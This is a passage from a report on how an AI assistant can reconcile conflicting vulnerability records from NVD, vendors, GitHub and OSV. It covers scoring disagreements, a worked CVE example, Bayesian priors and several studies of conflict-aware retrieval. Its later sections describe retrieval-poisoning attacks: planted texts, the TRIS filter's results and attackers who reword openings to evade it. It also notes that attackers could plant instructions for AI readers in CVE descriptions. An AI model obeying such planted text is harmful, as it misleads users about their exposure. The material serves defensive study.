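Vendors may also know things that outsiders don't. When NVD scores first, the odds of a disagreement about attack complexity are about 4.2 times as high for vendors as for other CNAs. Zhang and colleagues think this is reasonable, because vendors understand the technical conditions required to attack their own systems.

The auditors also tested how consistently people score. Three of their cybersecurity specialists rated a random sample of flaws, two to each flaw, and the pairs produced the same vector for only 8 of 69 flaws. An AI model was about as inconsistent. This low match rate overstates the disagreement, because two vectors are identical only if all eight ratings match. If the ratings were independent, two scorers who agreed on 76% of them would produce identical vectors about 12% of the time, which is what the auditors found. GitHub and NVD agreed on 82% of individual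 ratings in June 2026.

Two people in the same office differed about as much as two databases do, so some of the disagreement between databases is probably ordinary variation between scorers. It can't all be, because organisations have consistent habits on particular ratings. NIST also told the auditors that its analysts train for several months and double-check every score, so they may be more consistent than the auditors' specialists.

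No database has proved reliable enough on severity to be preferred automatically. The assistant should show both vectors and name the ratings that differ, because a user can often settle a disagreement about user interaction or privileges by checking their own system. The difference will rarely matter if both scores fall in the same severity band. Otherwise, the higher score is the safer provisional choice, though using it adds to the queue of urgent work.

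NVD remains useful as an outside check because its analysts have no stake in the products and score software from many vendors by one method. NIST has also been the only federal source of CPE product lists since CISA stopped producing them in December 2024. But NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when a CNA has supplied one. The Office of Inspector General recommended that it minimise scoring, which could free about $800,000 over two years. An assistant must therefore check who assigned the score on an NVD page before counting it as a second opinion.

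| Field | Source to prefer | What to check it against | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of a vendor's product or a distribution's package | The advisory from whoever built the installed copy | NVD's range | The advisory leaves out older releases |
| Versions of an open-source package | The maintainers' advisory, then GitHub's reviewed advisory or OSV | The commit that fixed the flaw | The record names the wrong package |
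| Severity | None by default: show the vendor's and NVD's vectors | The user's own configuration | The higher score overstates the danger |
| Affected products, if no advisory exists | NVD | The CVE record | NIST may not have analysed the flaw |

### One company's order of precedence

Some commercial tools already rank their sources in a fixed order. The security company OPSWAT describes its product's rule in *How Does OESIS Prioritize the Source of Truth for CVE Reporting?* The tool follows the vendor's advisory if there is one and NVD if there isn't. It uses other feeds, such as distribution repositories, to support these or fill gaps. The company argues that vendors know their code, build history and fixed versions, while NVD interprets information that came from the vendor.

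This is a seller's account of its own policy, written partly to explain why its results differ from competitors'. It gives no error rates, and the rule covers versions and remediation but not severity.

One of its examples shows the danger of following an advisory too literally. For CVE-2024-54534, Oracle's April 2025 update notice listed only Java 8u441 as affected. OPSWAT marks only that release, while some other scanners also mark every earlier one. OPSWAT concedes that it may be reasonable to assume earlier releases have the flaw too, since Oracle's updates are cumulative, but it leaves them out because Oracle did not confirm that they are affected.

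That policy avoids false alarms, but a user with an older release of Java 8 would get no warning. An assistant should distinguish between *affected*, *not affected* and *not stated*. Oracle's notice supports only *not stated* for the older releases, and the assistant should say so.

### A procedure, run on one CVE

Suppose a user has version 6.1908 of Microsoft 3D Viewer and asks whether CVE-2020-16918 affects it. According to OPSWAT, Microsoft's advisory refers to the CVE record, which lists the program as affected from version 7.0.0 and fixed in 7.2009.29132.0. Some other scanners report every version as affected. The table follows the question through seven steps.

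| Step | Result for this CVE | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the identifier in each database | Finds Microsoft's advisory and the CVE record | A misleading page gets in because it ranks well | Developers must maintain a connection to each database |
| Keep the source and date with every field | Links the limit of 7.0.0 to Microsoft and the date of its record | A version number loses its context | More data to store and longer prompts |
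| Count copies of one record once | Treats the advisory and the CVE record as one statement | Repetition outweighs better evidence | Software may merge independent findings |
| Compare versions with code | Puts 6.1908 before 7.0.0 | The model misorders version numbers | Each numbering scheme needs its own rules |
| Apply the stated precedence | Microsoft's range gives "not affected" | The model chooses by habit or reputation | The answer is wrong if the preferred source is wrong |
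| Show the disagreement | The answer mentions the scanners that list every version | The user takes a disputed answer as settled | Longer answers, and warnings that users may learn to ignore |
| Ask a person if the difference changes the action | Someone decides whether to update | A confident error closes the ticket | Staff time and delay |

Looking up the identifier may still return old data, because online databases can be out of date too, as Zhou and colleagues warn. The assistant therefore needs the date on which the publisher last changed the field. The date on a web page isn't enough, because a site that republished an old record yesterday would look newer than the original publisher's correction from last week.

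Removing copies by discarding whole pages with similar text can also remove a disagreement. The software should compare the records field by field, and merge two values only if they match and one publisher took its value from the other. Labels that show who supplied each value help identify copies, as do links between records. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by fine-tuning a model, but removing copies before the model reads the records works with any model and leaves a list that a person can inspect.

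Code should do the version arithmetic because version numbers are not decimals. Release 2.10 comes after 2.9, although 2.10 is the smaller decimal. For 3D Viewer, the program splits each version at the dots and compares the parts from left to right:

```
6.1908           →  6, 1908
7.0.0            →  7, 0, 0
7.2009.29132.0   →  7, 2009, 29132, 0

6 is less than 7, so 6.1908 comes before the affected range
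```

Other version schemes must be converted before a program can compare them. For example, Oracle's "8u441" and the installed version "8.0.4410.7" are the same Java release. For open-source packages, developers can leave the whole task to OSV's query service. Mandl and colleagues sent it each package and version, and it checked the version ranges and returned the identifiers of the flaws that applied. The service will still repeat any mistake in the underlying record.

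In this example the records lead to different actions, so a person should decide. OPSWAT reports that a review confirmed the wider range was a false positive, but it doesn't describe any test of version 6.1908 itself. Its argument depends on Microsoft listing 7.0.0 as the first affected version. If Microsoft's staff traced the flaw to that release, the user is safe. But the answer should be "not stated" if they never examined version 6. The person could ask Microsoft, or install the fixed release without needing to find out.

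An assistant shouldn't ask the user to settle most disagreements. If one record gives 2.8.3 as the fixed version, another gives 2.8.4, and the user already runs 2.9.0, which includes both fixes, the assistant can mention the disagreement and answer. If it asked for a decision every time, people would soon start approving without reading.

### What if the preferred source is wrong?

A fixed order gives the same answer whether or not the preferred source deserves its place. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, make this objection precise for conflicts between a retrieved text and a model's own knowledge. They give a system 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The average score of any fixed rule is then:

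```
Score = π × (average score when the text is right)
      + (1 − π) × (average score when the text is wrong)
```

Here π is the share of cases in which the retrieved text is right. A fixed rule's score changes linearly with π. Someone who knows π can switch rules accordingly, and so does at least as well as any fixed rule at every value of π.

The same reasoning applies to two advisories. Suppose a vendor and NVD give different fixed versions and exactly one of them is right:

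| How often the vendor is right | Score if the assistant always follows the vendor | Score if it always follows NVD | Best score for someone who knows the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The size of a disagreement doesn't show which record is right. Pham Van and Tran show that a measure of how far two sources differ can reveal a conflict but can't identify the correct source if its value is the same whichever one is right. They tested AdaCAD, a method that relies more on the retrieved text as the difference grows. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer from memory, wrong texts led to a wrong answer 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it. By the same logic, a gap between scores of 4.2 and 9.1 makes a dispute more important but gives no reason to prefer either score.

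The reply to this objection is to treat the order of precedence as a stated prior, meaning an initial estimate that evidence can change:

```
Odds that the vendor is right = prior odds × strength of the new evidence
```

Suppose the assistant's developers start with odds of 4 to 1 that the vendor is right. A code check then fails to find the patch in the release the vendor lists as fixed, a result the developers consider ten times as likely if the vendor is wrong. The odds that the vendor is right drop to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29%, so the assistant should stop following the vendor on that flaw.

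The prior can also change. If the developers' starting estimate counts as ten past cases, with the vendor right in eight, and the vendor is then right in only 11 of 20 confirmed disputes, the estimate falls from 80% to 63% (19 of 30).

An assistant with a stated prior can also use it to decide when to call in a person. If the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. But naming a fixed version that is too early can leave a system open to attack, so the penalty should be larger. If it is nine times the reward, the threshold rises to 90%.

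Pham Van and Tran built a system like this and tested it on questions whose supporting text they could make right, wrong or incomplete. They calculated its overall score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. The system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B, compared with 29.4 for the best competing method, and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 27.5. When the researchers gave the system the true value of π, it beat the best competitor at every mix of right and wrong texts, by up to 26 points.

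Those results don't transfer directly to advisories. In practice, an assistant wouldn't know the true π. The tested system weighed a text against the model's memory, not one publisher against another, and its gains vanished when the model lacked the relevant knowledge, as it would for a new CVE. Nobody seems to have counted how often vendors' advisories are right when they conflict with NVD, so the developers' first prior would be a guess, though they could write it down and correct it.

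### Do conflict-aware systems give better answers?

*ConflictRAG* tests a system that looks for contradictions before it answers. If the retriever returns five documents, the system checks all ten pairs. A small classifier settles 73% of the pairs, and a language model examines the rest. The system then ranks the sources when they conflict on facts, favours newer documents when information has changed, and presents every side when the sources differ in opinion.

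On a test set with planted conflicts, the detector found 86% of them, and 92% of the conflicts it reported were real. The system answered 65.8% to 71.4% of questions correctly on three datasets, 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points more than the best competing method. A model graded the answers, and their format may have raised their scores. When the researchers removed the notes about conflicts from the answers, the scores fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points. Correcting for this, they estimated the system's lead over the best competing method at 3.1 to 3.7 points.

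Its method for choosing a source picked the right one in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% when a model chose directly. Authority and recency had the most weight. But the method gives a criterion more weight when documents differ more on it, whether or not that criterion predicts which document is right. A language model also assigns the authority scores, so they could reflect the source preferences found in earlier experiments. The method did worst on conflicts of opinion, with 60.4% correct, and disputes over severity ratings are more like conflicts of opinion than factual ones.

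In a separate test, removing the notes about conflicts lowered correctness by only 1.3 points but cut the transparency rating from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. An assistant that hides disagreements would therefore score almost as well on a benchmark that measures only correctness.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR), a system that gives the model three extra signals: whether the text is relevant, whether it looks factually consistent, and whether the model could answer from memory. Its conflict detector had an F1 score of 84.3, at least five points above the competing methods. With TCR, the share of cases in which misleading text overrode the model's knowledge was 29.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary prompting.

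TCR did less well when Pham Van and Tran tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on their own benchmark, scoring 17.0 against 27.5 for the plain model. They were promoting a rival method, and the two benchmarks differ, but the result suggests that TCR's benefit depends heavily on the test. TCR also handles conflicts between a text and the model's memory, and its tests used models with 8 to 13 billion parameters.

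Neither study used advisories. Much of their methods is devoted to finding contradictions in free text, a problem that structured vulnerability records largely avoid. Once software has extracted the package, release line and fixed version, ordinary code can detect that 2.8.3 and 2.8.4 differ. Finding out why they differ is still difficult, and a learned detector trained on general knowledge has no special information about that.

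### Would a poisoning filter help?

Filters can remove many planted texts before the model sees them. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three checks:

- A second embedding model sorts the retrieved documents into groups by meaning, and the filter keeps the largest group.
- The filter rejects documents whose opening words closely repeat the question, a common trick for ranking well.
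- A language model answers the question from memory, and the filter drops documents that strongly contradict that answer unless they show evidence of a genuine update.

The standard version runs the third check only when the other two disagree. The researchers tested it against five planted texts per question:

| Question set | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter | Correct answers with the filter |
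|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% or less |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 76% or less |

The assistant answered only 13% to 33% of questions correctly when it was under attack without the filter. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the filter also removed useful evidence, so accuracy stayed 16 points below its level without any attack.

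An attacker who knows about the filter can reword the opening of each planted text. These attacks succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions. The rate fell to 15% only when the third check ran on every question, which added 16 to 19 seconds per answer. Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who also know which second embedding model the filter uses. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model.

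The filter is better at catching invented texts than at choosing between rival advisories. A genuine but lenient record should pass the first two checks because it has no suspicious opening and its text resembles the other records. The third check keeps any document that the model cannot judge, which will include most advisories about new flaws. Keeping the largest group could help an attacker if most of the retrieved pages copy the same wrong version. A filter is worth having for open web search, but it can't replace looking records up by identifier and counting duplicates only once.

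### How to test the procedure

Researchers could test this with real CVEs whose records conflict. They would save the vendor, NVD, GitHub and OSV records as they stood on one day, then work out the correct fixed version from the code. GitHub's links would usually lead them to the patch, but they would have to check each link, search every release line for the patch or a rewritten version of it, and run an exploit where one exists. Two people should do this separately, because experts often disagree about affected versions.

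The sample should include flaws where the vendor is wrong, flaws where NVD is wrong, and flaws where two fixed versions are both right because they belong to different packages. It also needs CVEs with no conflict, to show how often an assistant raises doubts without cause. Every CVE in the sample should be newer than the model's training data.

The pairs of older and newer CVE records that Zhou and colleagues published would not be enough, because the team included only flaws rated High and treated every update as correct.

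Each question would then go to the assistant with the same two records presented in different ways:

| What the researchers vary | Settings | What a changed answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Correct record first or last | The assistant favours a position |
| Number of copies | One of each, three of the correct record, or three of the wrong one | Repetition sways it |
| Source labels | True, swapped or absent | The publisher's name sways it |

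That makes 18 prompts per CVE, or 3,600 for 200 CVEs. The swapped labels would work only if the researchers also removed clues such as links and house style from the text. With 200 CVEs, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test could detect a large effect of repetition but not a small difference between models.

The assistant should get one mark for giving the correct version and another for disclosing the conflict, because a wrong answer gives the user a chance to catch the mistake only if it mentions the other version. Researchers should also count versions that are too early separately from those that are too late. Severity needs its own test because code alone cannot settle every rating. A good answer about severity would report both vectors and correctly explain the difference.

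Running the test with the full procedure, and then with each step removed in turn, would show which steps are worth the extra work. The researchers should also record how often the assistant asks for a human decision, because an assistant could avoid all wrong answers by referring every question to a person, but it would then be of little use.

### NIST's request for comments

NIST is considering changes that could make the records easier for assistants to use. On 12 August 2026 it published a request for information on modernising NVD for an age of AI, with 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NIST asked whether current identifiers, product names and scoring systems are good enough for AI-driven use (ANSI, 2026, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*), and how to make AI-driven decisions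 transparent and open to audit (CyberScoop, *NIST wants to overhaul its vulnerability database for the AI age*). It also asked how NVD could work better with vendor advisories and disclosure programmes, which is close to the problem of reconciling records.

NIST has also begun to use AI. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, a tool under development that will help enrich vulnerability records, and says the agency has started to revise the CPE naming scheme. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a session on 17 September about the design and early results of an AI agent workflow for enriching records. Such tools could shorten the backlog, but they won't necessarily make scores more consistent, since the auditors' AI model varied about as much as their specialists did.

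*NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a guide by the vulnerability-disclosure project disclose.io for people writing comments, warns that AI enrichment could produce wrong version ranges at scale and that scanners would treat them as fact. Attackers can also influence the text of CVE descriptions, so they might plant instructions for the AI that reads them. The guide recommends that NIST publish error rates, let people appeal mistakes and respond within a fixed time, and label which data a human has reviewed. An assistant could store that label with each field's source and date, and give less weight to version ranges that no human has reviewed.

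*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a response by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, calls for broader reform through four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system. Poireault reported that Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra would not yet trust AI to fix flaws in critical systems without human involvement. According to the disclose.io guide, NIST can't solve every problem with the data because the CVE Program and the CNAs control most of what enters the records.
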